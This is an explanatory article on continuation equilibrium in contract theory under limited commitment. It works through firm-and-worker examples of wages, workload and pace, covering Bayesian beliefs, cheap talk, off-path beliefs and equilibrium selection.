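# Continuation equilibrium in contracts with limited commitment

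## Contracts that leave part of the decision open

Continuation equilibrium is a solution concept in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party (the principal) sets contract terms for another (the agent) who knows something the principal does not. It describes how the two behave after they sign a contract that settles some decisions and leaves others for the principal to make later.

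Much of the classical theory assumes full commitment, meaning that the contract fixes every decision of the principal that matters to either side. Many real contracts fix only some of these decisions, which economists call limited or imperfect commitment. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2026) describes firms that commit to a base salary but not to workload, pace or scheduling, and buyers who specify price and delivery date but leave quality for later. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) gives the example of an investment bank whose fee schedule depends on the deal its client undertakes, while the client's chief executive remains free to choose the deal. An agent who sends a message to such a principal has to consider both what the contract grants in return and what the principal will do with the information.

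### A firm, a worker and an unsettled workload

Suppose a firm hires a worker who is either fast or slow. The worker knows which, and this private information is her type, θ. The firm knows only the prior μ, a probability distribution that puts one half on each type. The firm asks her which she is and promises a wage of 75 if she says "fast" and 60 if she says "slow". The possible answers form the message set M, which together with the wage rule is a mechanism, G: M → X.

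The wage is the contractible action x, since a court can check what the worker said and what the firm paid. The workload is the discretionary action y. No court could easily verify how hard a job has become, so the contract is silent on it and the firm decides after hearing the message. Events run in this order:

1. The firm offers the mechanism and the worker, who already knows her type, accepts it.
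2. The worker sends a message, which fixes her wage.
3. The firm revises its belief about her type and sets the workload.
4. Both receive their payoffs, which depend on the wage, the workload and the type.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentives. A fast worker's payoff is x − y, where x is the wage and y is the number of tasks. A slow worker finds each task twice as tiring, so her payoff is x − 2y. The firm wants 40 tasks from a fast worker and 20 from a slow one, and its loss grows with the square of the difference between y and the target. If it believes the worker is fast with probability p, it therefore sets y = 40p + 20(1 − p), the average of the two targets weighted by its belief.

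The parties can enforce x but not y, and the two may together set a single number. In one of Han and Xiong's examples, a commercial insurer files a standard premium and lets an underwriter raise or lower it by up to 25 percent for risks that are hard to write down. The later decision there revises the earlier one, whereas a wage and a workload are separate instruments, and the worker cares about each. The contractible decision can also limit which discretionary decisions remain feasible, as a part-time contract would limit hours. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003) allows for this.

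### When the contract fixes everything

Under full commitment, the firm would also write the workload into the contract. It would then struggle to choose among the many ways to extract information, such as questionnaires, haggling and several rounds of offers, but two results narrow the search.

One is the revelation principle, which says that a direct mechanism can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any procedure the principal might use. In a direct mechanism, the messages are the agent's possible types, and the terms make it optimal to report honestly. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, proves this with a thought experiment in which a trustworthy mediator collects an honest report from each participant, works out the lies each would have told in the original procedure, and carries out whatever those lies would have led to. If a participant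 could gain by lying to the mediator, she could also have gained by changing her strategy in the original procedure, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Krishna and Morgan separate the principle into two components. The first is that the principal can restrict attention to direct mechanisms, and the second is that, within these, she can restrict attention to equilibria in which the agent tells the truth.

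Keeping both sides honest can still mean losing some beneficial trades, and an example of Myerson's shows how much this loss depends on commitment. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, each value equally likely and known only to its owner. If a mediator recommends trade whenever there is a gain, at a price halfway between the reported values, a seller with value $0 expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. Among plans that treat the two sides alike and keep both honest, even the one with the most trade lets some beneficial trades fail. Under that plan, when only one side is eager to trade (a seller with value $0 or a buyer with value $100), they trade with probability 5/6, and the eager side gains $20 if they do.

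The one-in-six chance that the mediator does not complete those trades keeps the seller honest. If the mediator always completed them at the same prices, the seller with value $0 would expect 35 from honesty and 40 from lying. But once the reports are in, the mediator knows that the trade is worthwhile. A mediator free to reconsider would complete it, which would remove the seller's reason to be honest.

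The other result is the taxation principle, which Martimort and Stole's *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (2001) credits to Roger Guesnerie and Jean-Charles Rochet. The principal posts a menu of outcomes and lets the agent choose, as a tax schedule does, instead of asking for her type. For any honest direct mechanism, there is a menu that leads to the same outcome. Our firm could offer 60 for 20 tasks or 85 for 40 tasks. A fast worker would net 40 from the smaller job and 45 from the larger, so she takes the larger. A slow worker would net 20 from the smaller job and 5 from the larger, so she takes the smaller. The firm learns the worker's type from her choice, but by then it has nothing left to decide.

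### Why honest reporting unravels

The contract that fixes only the wage pays 75 for "fast" and 60 for "slow". If the worker reports honestly and the firm believes her, it assigns 40 tasks after "fast" and 20 after "slow". A fast worker then gets 75 − 40 = 35 if she tells the truth and 60 − 20 = 40 if she says "slow". She gains by lying, so honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium.

A firm with full commitment could fix this without changing either wage by promising 25 tasks to anyone who says "slow". The lie would then yield 60 − 25 = 35, no better than the truth, and a slow worker would still prefer her own message. But if everyone is honest, the firm knows that a worker who says "slow" is slow, and it wants 20 tasks from her. No court will enforce the promise of 25, so the firm has no reason to keep it. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2022) describes the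 general problem: an honest report reveals the agent's type to the principal, so the agent may misreport unless the principal can commit not to react.

The firm can still pay for honesty. If it raises the wage for "fast" to at least 80, the fast worker has no reason to pretend, and as long as that wage is at most 100, neither does the slow worker. But in Krishna and Morgan's model, paying for full honesty is always possible and never optimal. There, an adviser knows a state of the world that can take any value in a range, and the principal can make payments but never collect them. Payments at the top of the range are close to zero, but incentives link the payments across states, so inducing honesty at the top raises what the principal must pay in every state below. The principal does better by letting the adviser be vague about the highest states.

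### Between full commitment and cheap talk

Limited commitment lies between full commitment and no commitment. The revelation and taxation principles apply when the contract leaves no decision to discretion. When no decision is contractible, the agent's message is cheap talk, which has no direct effect on anyone's payoff but can still matter because the listener may act on it.

How much the worker's message can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests agree. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) also uses a firm and a worker of unknown ability. If the worker wants the demanding job only when she is able, the firm can believe her when she says she is able. If she wants the job whatever her ability, her words carry no information. In the example of the unsettled workload, the messages are informative only because of the difference in pay between 75 and 60. With a single flat wage,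 both types would send whichever message led to fewer tasks, and the firm would assign 30 tasks to everyone.

When the parties' interests partly agree, talk can be informative but imprecise. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the informed party then reports, in effect, only which interval her information lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem stands. In a simple example, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants a decision equal to the state, the agent wants it higher by 0.1, and each loses the square of the distance from the preferred decision. In one equilibrium, the agent says "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for states above, and the principal chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. An agent who observes exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which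 is 0.25 away from both decisions, so she is indifferent. She strictly prefers to say "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it. For a general bias b, the cutoff is 1/2 − 2b. It reaches zero at b = 1/4, and the agent's report then conveys no information.

Cheap talk also has an equilibrium in which the speaker conveys nothing, even if the speaker and listener have identical interests. The listener ignores the words, so the speaker may as well babble, and because the speaker babbles, the listener is right to ignore the words. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the two share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, but the usual definition of equilibrium does not exclude it.

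For cases like the insurer's, Han and Xiong use a parameter α to vary the degree of commitment between the extremes. The principal commits to a baseline x and may later add a revision y of at most α in either direction. When α = 0, the principal has full commitment. A larger α gives the principal more discretion, and if the baseline were also removed, the problem would move towards cheap talk.

### What the firm learns from a message

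Between perfect honesty and babbling there are messages that shift the firm's belief part of the way, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. The posterior probability of a type, after a message, is the prior probability of that type times the probability that it sends the message, divided by the total probability of the message:

p(θ | m) = μ(θ) q(m | θ) / Σ μ(θ′) q(m | θ′),

where the sum runs over all types θ′ and q is the agent's messaging strategy, the probabilities with which each type sends each message.

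Suppose a fast worker says "slow" one time in three, while a slow worker always says "slow". Out of 600 workers, 300 are fast, and 100 of those say "slow" along with all 300 slow workers. The posterior probability that a worker who says "slow" is fast is therefore p = 100/400 = 1/4, down from the prior of 1/2, and the firm assigns 40 × 1/4 + 20 × 3/4 = 25 tasks. Only fast workers say "fast", so after that message the firm's belief rises to 1 and it assigns 40 tasks.

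With wages of 75 for "fast" and 60 for "slow", a fast worker gets 75 − 40 = 35 from reporting "fast" and 60 − 25 = 35 from reporting "slow", so she is willing to mix the two in any proportion, including two to one. A slow worker gets 60 − 50 = 10 from "slow" and 75 − 80 = −5 from "fast", so she reports "slow". The firm could not credibly promise to assign 25 tasks after "slow" if all workers reported honestly, but it now wants to assign that number because a worker who reports "slow" might be fast.

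Economists call such an arrangement a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the standard solution concept for multi-stage games with private information. *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2007) states three conditions for such a mechanism: the principal's action after each message is best given its belief, each type's messages are best given those actions, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule whenever possible. The rule cannot be applied to messages that no type sends, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Continuation equilibrium applies these conditions to the play that follows a given contract.

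In the same example, the proof of the revelation principle fails when the firm controls the workload. Myerson's mediator would ask for an honest report and lie on the worker's behalf. After "fast", it would set a wage of 75 with 40 tasks two times in three, and a wage of 60 with 25 tasks otherwise. This works with full commitment, and a fast worker still expects 35. But a firm that hears the honest report and controls the workload will assign 40 tasks in both cases. Her expected payoff then falls to 30, while saying "slow" to a firm that believes her would give her 40. The firm will assign 25 tasks only if it remains uncertain about her type. Bester and Strausz show in their 2003 paper that a device could maintain this uncertainty by garbling an honest report before the firm sees it. If the firm hears the worker directly, she must sometimes lie to keep it uncertain. *Contracting with Imperfect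 Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) replaces the revelation principle with a result that allows for such lies. The principal can still optimally ask for the agent's type, and the truth is still an optimal answer, but the agent may not always give it.

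## What a continuation equilibrium requires

The firm has already posted its two wages when the worker speaks, and continuation equilibrium takes that offer as given. Laffont and Tirole defined the concept in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988) for a regulator who pays a company over two periods and cannot commit in the first period to the terms of the second. They listed the requirements for an equilibrium of the whole relationship, then dropped the requirement that the regulator choose its first payment scheme optimally, which leaves "an equilibrium for an exogenously given first-period incentive scheme". An economist can then work out what each contract would lead to, including contracts that no sensible principal would offer, and compare them.

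Game theorists also use the term more broadly, for an equilibrium of the rest of a game after some history of moves. Doval and Skreta use it in this sense in their model of a principal who offers a new mechanism each period. The continuation equilibrium that follows when the agent refuses an offer may depend on which offer she refused. In the narrower sense, which Han and Xiong describe as standard in work on limited commitment, the history is the offer of a particular contract. Since the principal makes the offer, it reveals nothing about the agent, and the principal still holds the prior μ. But the principal does not know the agent's type, so an equilibrium has to specify beliefs as well as actions.

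### The conditions for a fixed mechanism

Let u(x, y, θ) be the agent's payoff, v(x, y, θ) the principal's payoff, and y(m) the discretionary action that follows message m. For a fixed mechanism G, a continuation equilibrium consists of a messaging strategy q, a rule y(m) and posteriors p. In their paper on noisy communication, Bester and Strausz state the conditions for a principal who may receive a garbled version of the agent's report. If nothing garbles the report, and payments count as part of x, their conditions become:

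1. Each type sends only messages that are best for her. If q(m | θ) > 0, then u(G(m), y(m), θ) ≥ u(G(m′), y(m′), θ) for every message m′ in M.
2. After every message m in M, y(m) maximises Σ p(θ | m) v(G(m), y, θ) over the actions y that remain feasible once G(m) is fixed.
3. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule after every message that has positive total probability.

The agent evaluates each message by both the action the contract grants in response and the action she expects the principal to take. The principal's action depends on its beliefs, its beliefs depend on the agent's strategy, and the agent's strategy depends on the principal's action, so all three must be consistent with one another.

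The agent must also be willing to take part. Han and Xiong's definition requires each type's payoff to be at least U(θ), the value of her outside option, so a contract that some type would refuse has no continuation equilibrium. The usual remedy, which Doval and Skreta also use, is to add a message that means "no deal" and leads to the outside option. Bester and Strausz instead impose participation as a separate constraint when the principal chooses a contract, and Laffont and Tirole let the company quit in either period.

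In the example of the unsettled workload, the firm pays 75 for "fast" and 60 for "slow", and fast workers say "slow" one time in three. A fast worker nets 35 and a slow worker nets 10. Both types take part if they can get 0 elsewhere. If slow workers could get 12 elsewhere, they would leave, and the arrangement would fail even though every message is a best reply.

### A continuum of types

The formula for Bayes' rule works when there are finitely many types and messages. Suppose instead that the type is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and that each type reports her exact number. The principal should believe the report, but every report has probability zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

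Multiplying both sides of the formula by its denominator, the total probability of the message, gives a version that extends to this case:

p(θ | m) Σ μ(θ′) q(m | θ′) = μ(θ) q(m | θ).

Each side is the probability that the type is θ and the message is m. The right side computes it from the agent's strategy, and the left side computes it from the principal's beliefs. Han and Xiong require the same agreement for sets of types and messages. For every measurable set E₁ of types and every measurable set E₂ of messages,

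∫_{E₁} q(θ)[E₂] μ(dθ) = ∫_Θ ( ∫_{E₂} p(m)[E₁] q(θ)[dm] ) μ(dθ).

Here q(θ)[E₂] is the probability that type θ sends a message in E₂, and p(m)[E₁] is the probability that the principal gives to E₁ after message m. For example, let E₁ be the types below 0.5 and E₂ the reports between 0.4 and 0.6. Under exact reporting, the only types in E₁ that send a report in E₂ are those between 0.4 and 0.5, so the left side is 0.1. A principal who believes each report gives E₁ probability one after reports below 0.5 and zero after reports above it, so the right side is also 0.1. If the principal ignored the reports and gave E₁ probability one half after each of them, the right side would still be 0.1. But if E₂ were instead the reports between 0.4 and 0.5, that principal's beliefs would make the right side 0.05, while the left side would still be 0.1. The condition therefore has to hold for every pair of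 sets.

The integral form determines beliefs only up to sets of messages with probability zero. For example, changing the belief after the single report 0.3 would not change either integral. But the principal would still have to respond optimally to the new belief, and that response must not let any type gain by reporting 0.3.

Han and Xiong write the agent's condition as an integral too:

∫_M u(G(m), y(m), θ) q(θ)[dm] ≥ max{ U(θ), sup_m u(G(m), y(m), θ) }.

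The left side is the average payoff from the messages that type θ sends. An average cannot exceed the supremum, the lowest number that no message's payoff exceeds, so the two must be equal, and the agent must send best messages with probability one. With infinitely many messages, there may be no best one. If the messages were all the numbers below 1, and the agent were paid a wage equal to the number she sent, for the same workload, she could always do better by sending a higher number, and the contract would have no continuation equilibrium.

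### Mixed messages and best replies

When the wages are 75 and 60, messages can convey information only if at least one type of worker mixes between them. Honest reporting fails because a fast worker gains by saying "slow". Reversed reporting, in which fast workers say "slow" and slow workers say "fast", also fails. The firm would infer each worker's type and assign 40 tasks after "slow" and 20 after "fast", so a fast worker would gain by saying "fast", netting 55 instead of 20.

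The proportion of fast workers who say "slow" must be one in three. A fast worker mixes only if "slow" leads to 25 tasks, and the firm chooses 25 only if it assigns probability 1/4 to the worker being fast. If fast workers say "slow" with probability s and slow workers always do, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of s/(1 + s), which equals 1/4 when s = 1/3.

So the worker's probability of lying has to make the firm's response optimal, even though the worker herself is indifferent between the messages. The game theorist John Harsanyi offered an interpretation under which it may seem less odd that an indifferent person lies exactly one time in three. If fast workers differ slightly in how much they mind a task, nearly all of them strictly prefer one message or the other. About a third of them say "slow", and the firm cannot see the differences that lead them to do so.

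The workload of 25 is a best reply. When the firm sets it, the worker has already sent her message and the contract has already determined her wage, so the firm considers only how well the workload suits the workers who are likely to have sent that message. Bester and Strausz call the requirement that the firm choose a best reply the "no-commitment constraint."

The firm would do better if it could promise the same 25 tasks after "slow". Suppose its cost is the wage plus the square of the gap between the workload and its target for the worker's type. In the equilibrium with mixing, one worker in three says "fast" and costs 75. The other two each cost 60 in wages plus an average squared gap of 75. For a quarter of the workers who say "slow", the workload of 25 is 15 below the target, and for the rest it is 5 above. The expected cost is 115 per worker. If the firm could promise 25 tasks after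 "slow", every fast worker could report honestly without losing anything. Fast workers would then cost 75 each and slow workers 60 + 25 = 85, an average of 80.

### Messages that nobody sends

Condition 2 applies to every message in M, including off-path messages, which no type sends. Bayes' rule does not determine the belief after such a message, so one may choose any belief when constructing an equilibrium, but the principal's action must be optimal for that belief. Laffont and Tirole likewise require the regulator's second-period scheme to be optimal for its beliefs even off the equilibrium path.

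This rules out empty threats. Suppose that every worker says "slow". The firm learns nothing and assigns 30 tasks, so a fast worker nets 60 − 30 = 30. A threat to assign 50 tasks to anyone who says "fast" would deter her, because she would net only 25. But no belief makes 50 tasks optimal for the firm, which wants 40 from a worker it knows to be fast and fewer from anyone else. Even at 40 tasks, a fast worker nets 35 from saying "fast", so she says it and the proposed equilibrium fails.

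Now suppose that every worker says "fast". The firm again learns nothing and assigns 30 tasks. A fast worker nets 75 − 30 = 45, and a slow worker nets 75 − 60 = 15. If the firm took the word "slow" at face value, a slow worker would do better to use it, since 20 tasks at a wage of 60 would leave her with 20. But nobody says "slow" in this equilibrium, so the belief after it is free. Let the firm believe that a worker who says "slow" is fast with probability p. It then assigns 20 + 20p tasks, and a slow worker who says "slow" gets

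60 − 2(20 + 20p) = 20 − 40p.

This is at most 15 if p is at least 1/8. A fast worker could get no more than 40 by saying "slow", which is less than the 45 she has. So everyone saying "fast" is a continuation equilibrium, and any belief p between 1/8 and 1 supports it.

A belief in that range is hard to defend here, because a fast worker would lose by saying "slow" however the firm reacted, while a slow worker could gain. In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a stronger requirement called the intuitive criterion. It requires the principal to give no weight to types that could not gain from a deviation when other types could. The firm would then conclude that a worker who says "slow" is slow and assign 20 tasks, so slow workers would deviate and this would no longer be an equilibrium. The equilibrium in which fast workers mix would still satisfy the requirement, because workers send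 both messages and Bayes' rule determines the firm's belief after each.

Sequential equilibrium, a more common refinement, would not remove the equilibrium in which everyone says "fast". It requires beliefs to be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when every type might send any message by mistake, as the mistakes become vanishingly rare. If one slow worker in 1,000 and one fast worker in 7,000 say "slow" by mistake, a worker who says "slow" is fast with probability 1/8. This probability stays the same if both mistakes become rarer in the same proportion. With one round of messages and finitely many types, each with positive prior probability, every off-path belief is the limit for some pattern of mistakes.

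The refinement can matter when there are several rounds. Doval and Skreta compare it with their own version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium and find only one difference. Under their version, a principal who has ruled out a type may assign it positive probability again after the agent deviates.

Off-path beliefs can also be ordinary. In one proof, Han and Xiong replace a contract with one that has more messages. They assign each unused message the belief and discretionary action that followed an original message with the same contractible action. The extra messages give the agent nothing she could not already obtain, so she has no reason to send them.

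### What each type ends up with

The many beliefs that support everyone saying "fast" make no difference to what anyone receives. Economists therefore describe the outcome separately, as an allocation, which gives each type a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). In Han and Xiong's notation, for any set E of such pairs,

z(θ)[E] = q(θ)[{m : (G(m), y(m)) ∈ E}],

which is the probability that type θ sends a message leading to a pair in E.

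When fast workers mix, they receive the pair (75, 40) with probability 2/3 and (60, 25) with probability 1/3, while slow workers receive (60, 25) for certain. When everyone says "fast", both types receive (75, 30). Off-path beliefs are not part of the allocation, but they help determine which allocations an equilibrium can support.

The expected payoffs of both sides depend only on the allocation. For the principal, with finitely many types and messages, the payoff is

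Σ μ(θ) Σ q(m | θ) v(G(m), y(m), θ),

where the outer sum runs over types and the inner one over messages. Allocations also make it possible to compare contracts with different message sets. A strategy for answering "fast" or "slow" has no meaning in a contract that asks for a number, but both contracts may give each type the same wage and workload. For this reason, Han and Xiong state their results on how far one can simplify a contract in terms of allocations rather than strategies.

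### Choosing among equilibria

The contract with wages of 75 and 60 has two equilibrium allocations. The comparison below shows that the workers and the firm disagree about which is better. It also includes a contract that pays a wage of 60 whatever the worker says. The firm's cost is calculated as before.

| Contract and equilibrium | Fast worker's payoff | Slow worker's payoff | Firm's expected cost |
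|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and 60, fast workers mix | 35 | 10 | 115 |
| 75 and 60, everyone says "fast" | 45 | 15 | 175 |
| Flat wage of 60 | 30 | 0 | 160 |

A firm should offer 75 and 60 if it expects the fast workers to mix, but it would do better with the flat wage if it expects everyone to say "fast". A contract's value therefore depends on both its terms and which equilibrium follows.

The babbling equilibrium of cheap talk also exists under any contract whose contractible action is the same after every message, provided that the principal has a best action under the prior. If the contractible action varies, the agent may prefer one message to another. For example, if the wage is 75 after "fast" and 60 after "slow", and the firm assigns 30 tasks after either message, every worker would say "fast". The firm still learns nothing, but only because its belief after hearing "slow" deters slow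 workers from saying it.

With a single principal, the usual convention is to select the equilibrium the principal likes best. Bester and Strausz write this into the principal's problem by having the principal maximise over the discretionary actions and the posteriors as well as the terms of the contract, subject to the equilibrium conditions. This maximisation selects the best equilibrium for the principal, but it does not mean that the principal literally chooses what to believe.

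One argument for the convention is that the principal writes the contract and can explain how it expects the agent to use the messages. If the explanation describes an equilibrium, an agent who expects the principal to act on it has no reason to depart from it. The argument is stronger when both sides gain from the same equilibrium. In the earlier cheap-talk example, where the agent wants a decision 0.1 higher than the principal wants, the principal's expected loss is about 0.031 when the agent reports "low" or "high" and about 0.083 when she babbles. Reporting "low" or "high" also reduces the agent's loss, averaged over the states, by the same amount.

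In the wage example, both types of worker would rather have everyone say "fast", so they have a reason not to follow the firm's explanation. The intuitive criterion favours the firm in this example, but not always. If x is constant, the agent can babble by sending every message at random, and then there are no off-path beliefs for the criterion to restrict.

Under full commitment, contract theorists make a milder assumption of this kind, that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. A small extra payment can usually make her strictly prefer to do so. Doval and Skreta point out that choosing between continuation equilibria is not always a matter of breaking ties, because the players may not be indifferent between them. A payment may help little in the wage example, where everyone saying "fast" remains an equilibrium as long as "fast" pays at least 60 and no less than "slow". This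 equilibrium is supported by the belief that anyone who says "slow" is fast.

Some of the main results depend on selecting an equilibrium that favours the principal. The revelation principle that Bester and Strausz proved in 2001 for limited commitment applies only to incentive-efficient equilibria. As Evans and Reiche restate the definition, an equilibrium is incentive-efficient if no other equilibrium gives the principal more while leaving the payoff of each type of agent unchanged.

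Doval and Skreta argue that this is restrictive when a relationship has no final period. Applying it in every period limits attention to equilibria with a Markov structure, in which past events matter only through the current state, such as the principal's belief. This class may exclude the principal's best equilibrium, because the prospect of a bad continuation can deter the principal from deviating earlier. The selection rule also changes when there are several principals, since a principal who switches contracts cannot count on a favourable equilibrium afterwards.

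Other results hold whichever continuation equilibrium the parties play. For example, Laffont and Tirole proved that, when the company's efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme has a continuation equilibrium in which every efficiency level produces a different cost.

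## A worked example: setting the pace of work

A principal who faces only two types can often induce full separation, although Laffont and Tirole's regulator, who faces a whole range of types, never can. Full separation may still cost the principal more than it is worth, as in an example that Bester and Strausz solved in 2001. They based it on the labour market model in Miyazaki's *The Rat Race and Internal Labor Markets* (1977), in which firms employ workers of differing productivity under a single wage structure.

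A worker is type 1 or type 2 with equal probability, and only she knows which. She sends the firm a message, and the firm can commit to a wage w for each message. After hearing the message, the firm sets her pace of work y, which no contract can fix in advance.

| | Firm's payoff before paying the wage | Worker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10y − y² | y²/5 |
| Type 2 | 10y − y²/4 | y²/6 |

The worker's payoff is her wage minus her cost, or zero if she turns the job down. Type 2 is the more efficient worker. Her cost is lower at any given pace, and the firm loses less when it hurries her. The firm's loss might be output lost to mistakes made in haste.

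### The pace the firm will choose

Let p be the firm's posterior probability that the worker is type 1. Its expected payoff before the wage is

10y − [p + (1 − p)/4] y².

Setting the derivative with respect to y equal to zero gives

y = 5 / [p + (1 − p)/4] = 20 / (1 + 3p).

The firm sets a pace of 5 if it is sure of type 1 and 20 if it is sure of type 2. At the prior probability of 1/2 on type 1 it chooses 8, and at a posterior of 1/3 it chooses 10.

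This formula leaves out the wage, because the firm already owes it, and the burden of the effort, because that falls on the worker. But she foresees the pace when she decides whether to sign, so the firm compensates her for the effort in advance by agreeing to a higher wage.

This reduces the joint gain, which is the firm's payoff before the wage minus the worker's cost, only slightly with type 1 but substantially with type 2. With type 1, the joint gain is largest at a pace of about 4.2, where it is 20.8, and it is still 20 at the firm's chosen pace of 5. With type 2, it peaks at 60 when the pace is 12, but a firm that knows it has a type 2 worker sets a pace of 20, which lowers the joint gain to 33.3.

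### Learning everything or nothing

Suppose first that the firm induces both types to report honestly. It will then set a pace of 5 for a worker who reports type 1 and 20 for a worker who reports type 2. A type 1 worker needs a wage of 5 to cover her cost of 25/5. A type 2 worker's cost is 400/6, or about 66.7, but she needs a higher wage than that to report honestly. If she claimed to be type 1, she would collect 5 for work that costs her only 25/6, leaving her 0.83. The firm therefore has to pay her 67.5. A type 1 worker would not claim to be type 2 for that wage, because a pace of 20 would cost her 80.

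The firm earns 50 − 25 − 5 = 20 from a type 1 worker and 200 − 100 − 67.5 = 32.5 from a type 2 worker. Its expected payoff is 26.25.

Alternatively, the firm could ask nothing and offer everyone the same wage. It keeps its prior of 1/2 and sets a pace of 8. Type 1's cost is 64/5, so the lowest wage that both types accept is 12.8. The expected payoff is

80 − 64 × 5/8 − 12.8 = 27.2.

So the firm earns more with no information than with full information. It would do much worse by offering a wage of 66.7 that only type 2 accepts, since it would earn 33.3 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 16.7.

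### Letting type 1 mix

The best contract lies between these extremes. Bester and Strausz have the firm pay 5 for the message "type 1" and 20 for the message "type 2". A type 2 worker always reports honestly, while a type 1 worker sends each message with probability one half. This satisfies every condition for a continuation equilibrium:

1. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Only type 1 workers say "type 1", so the posterior after that message is p = 1. Out of 400 workers, 100 type 1 workers and all 200 type 2 workers say "type 2", so the posterior after that message is p = 100/300 = 1/3.
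2. The pace is optimal given those beliefs. The formula gives 5 after "type 1" and 10 after "type 2".
3. Type 1 is willing to mix. She gets 5 − 25/5 = 0 from the honest message and 20 − 100/5 = 0 from the other.
4. Type 2 prefers the truth. She gets 20 − 100/6 = 3.33 by saying "type 2" and would get 5 − 25/6 = 0.83 by saying "type 1".
5. Both types are willing to take the job, since neither gets less than zero.

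Workers send both messages, so there are no off-path beliefs to specify.

A quarter of workers say "type 1", and the firm earns 20 from each. It earns an average of 100 − 100 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4) − 20 = 30 per worker from the other three quarters. The firm's expected payoff is 1/4 × 20 + 3/4 × 30 = 27.5.

To see why type 1 should mix half and half, let s be the probability that she says "type 2". The posterior after that message is s/(1 + s), and the pace is y = 20(1 + s)/(1 + 4s). To keep type 1 indifferent, the wage for "type 2" has to equal her cost, y²/5. The firm's expected payoff is then

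10(1 − s) + ½(1 + s)(5y − y²/5).

This reaches its maximum of 27.5 at s = 1/2. At s = 1 the firm learns nothing and the payoff is 27.2, as with the single wage. But as s approaches zero, the payoff approaches 20, compared with 26.25 from full separation. For type 1 to be willing to say "type 2" even occasionally, the wage for that message has to compensate her for a pace of almost 20, so it must be almost 80, whereas 67.5 is enough if she never says it. A small amount of lying is therefore worse for the firm than none, and mixing is better than full separation only when type 1 lies at least about one time in six.

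The firm could also have type 2 mix while type 1 reports honestly. Its payoff then ranges from about 26.1 to 27.2, so it never does better than with the single wage. The two types cannot both mix between messages that lead to different paces, because each would need the difference in wages to equal the difference in her own costs, and a faster pace always adds more to type 1's cost than to type 2's.

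Bester and Strausz describe this kind of case-by-case checking as laborious, and full commitment usually makes it unnecessary. Under full commitment, when the types are ordered by efficiency, as they are here, the firm normally has to worry only about an efficient worker pretending to be inefficient. In the contract that yields 27.5, however, the inefficient worker has to be indifferent, and the efficient worker strictly prefers to tell the truth. Bester and Strausz also show that 27.5 is the most the firm can earn when it hears the worker's message directly, though it can earn somewhat more if a device garbles her report.

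### If the contract could fix the pace

With full commitment, the firm chooses both paces along with the wages. It pays type 1 just enough to cover her cost, y₁²/5. Type 2 could claim to be type 1 and keep the difference between their costs, y₁²/5 − y₁²/6 = y₁²/30, so the firm has to leave her that much. Its expected payoff is

½[10y₁ − y₁² − y₁²/5] + ½[10y₂ − y₂²/4 − y₂²/6 − y₁²/30].

The best paces are y₁ = 150/37, or about 4.05, and y₂ = 12. The wages are about 3.3 and 24.5, and the firm's payoff is about 40.1. Type 1 would lose about 4.3 by claiming to be type 2, so she reports honestly.

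The table compares the four contracts. The payoff of 27.5 is Bester and Strausz's figure, and the other three are calculated directly from the payoff functions in their example.

| Contract | Paces | Wages | Type 2's payoff | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | 5 and 20 | 5 and 67.5 | 0.83 | 26.25 |
| Single wage | 8 | 12.8 | 2.13 | 27.2 |
| Partial separation | 5 and 10 | 5 and 20 | 3.33 | 27.5 |
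| Full commitment | 4.05 and 12 | 3.3 and 24.5 | 0.55 | 40.1 |

Type 1's payoff is zero in every row. Type 2 earns the most under partial separation and the least when the firm can commit.

### Why the firm gains from knowing less

The high wage for type 2 is only one reason full separation is unattractive. If the firm could observe the worker's type without paying to learn it, but still could not commit to a pace, it would pay 5 to type 1 and 66.7 to type 2. Its average earnings would be 26.7, which is less than it earns when it does not know the type.

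In the pace-of-work example, information is harmful because it leads the firm to set a pace that it has to pay for in advance. In Krishna and Morgan's model, by contrast, free information would help the principal, and full honesty is too expensive only because of the payments it requires.

When some type 1 workers say "type 2", the firm becomes cautious and cuts the pace after that message from 20 to 10, close to the efficient pace of 12. The joint gain from a type 2 worker rises from 33.3 to 58.3. But each type 1 worker who says "type 2" now works at a pace of 10 instead of 5, and the joint gain from her falls from 20 to −20. Averaged over all workers, the first change adds 12.5 to the joint gain and the second subtracts 10. The firm keeps half of the remaining 2.5, which raises its payoff from 26.25 to 27.5. The other half goes to type 2 workers, whose payoff rises from 0.83 to 3.33.

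Without commitment, the firm earns about 12.6 less than the 40.1 it could earn by committing to a pace. If it can commit, the worker's private information lowers its earnings by only about 0.3, since a firm that also knew her type would earn about 40.4.

### What the 27.5 depends on

Under partial separation, the firm loses 20 on each type 1 worker who says "type 2" and earns 55 on each type 2 worker. Miyazaki also describes productive workers subsidising less productive ones within a firm, but in that model the firm breaks even overall.

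Because of this subsidy, the contract can fail if the worker can leave after seeing the pace, as she can in an employment example of Han and Xiong. Suppose that leaving gives her zero and saves the firm her wage. After hearing "type 2", the firm could raise the pace from 10 to 10.9. Type 1 workers would quit, since their cost would exceed 20, but type 2 workers would stay. The firm's average payoff after that message would rise from 30 to about 39.5, so a pace of 10 would no longer be a best reply. Bester and Strausz's contract works because the worker can refuse the job only at the start.

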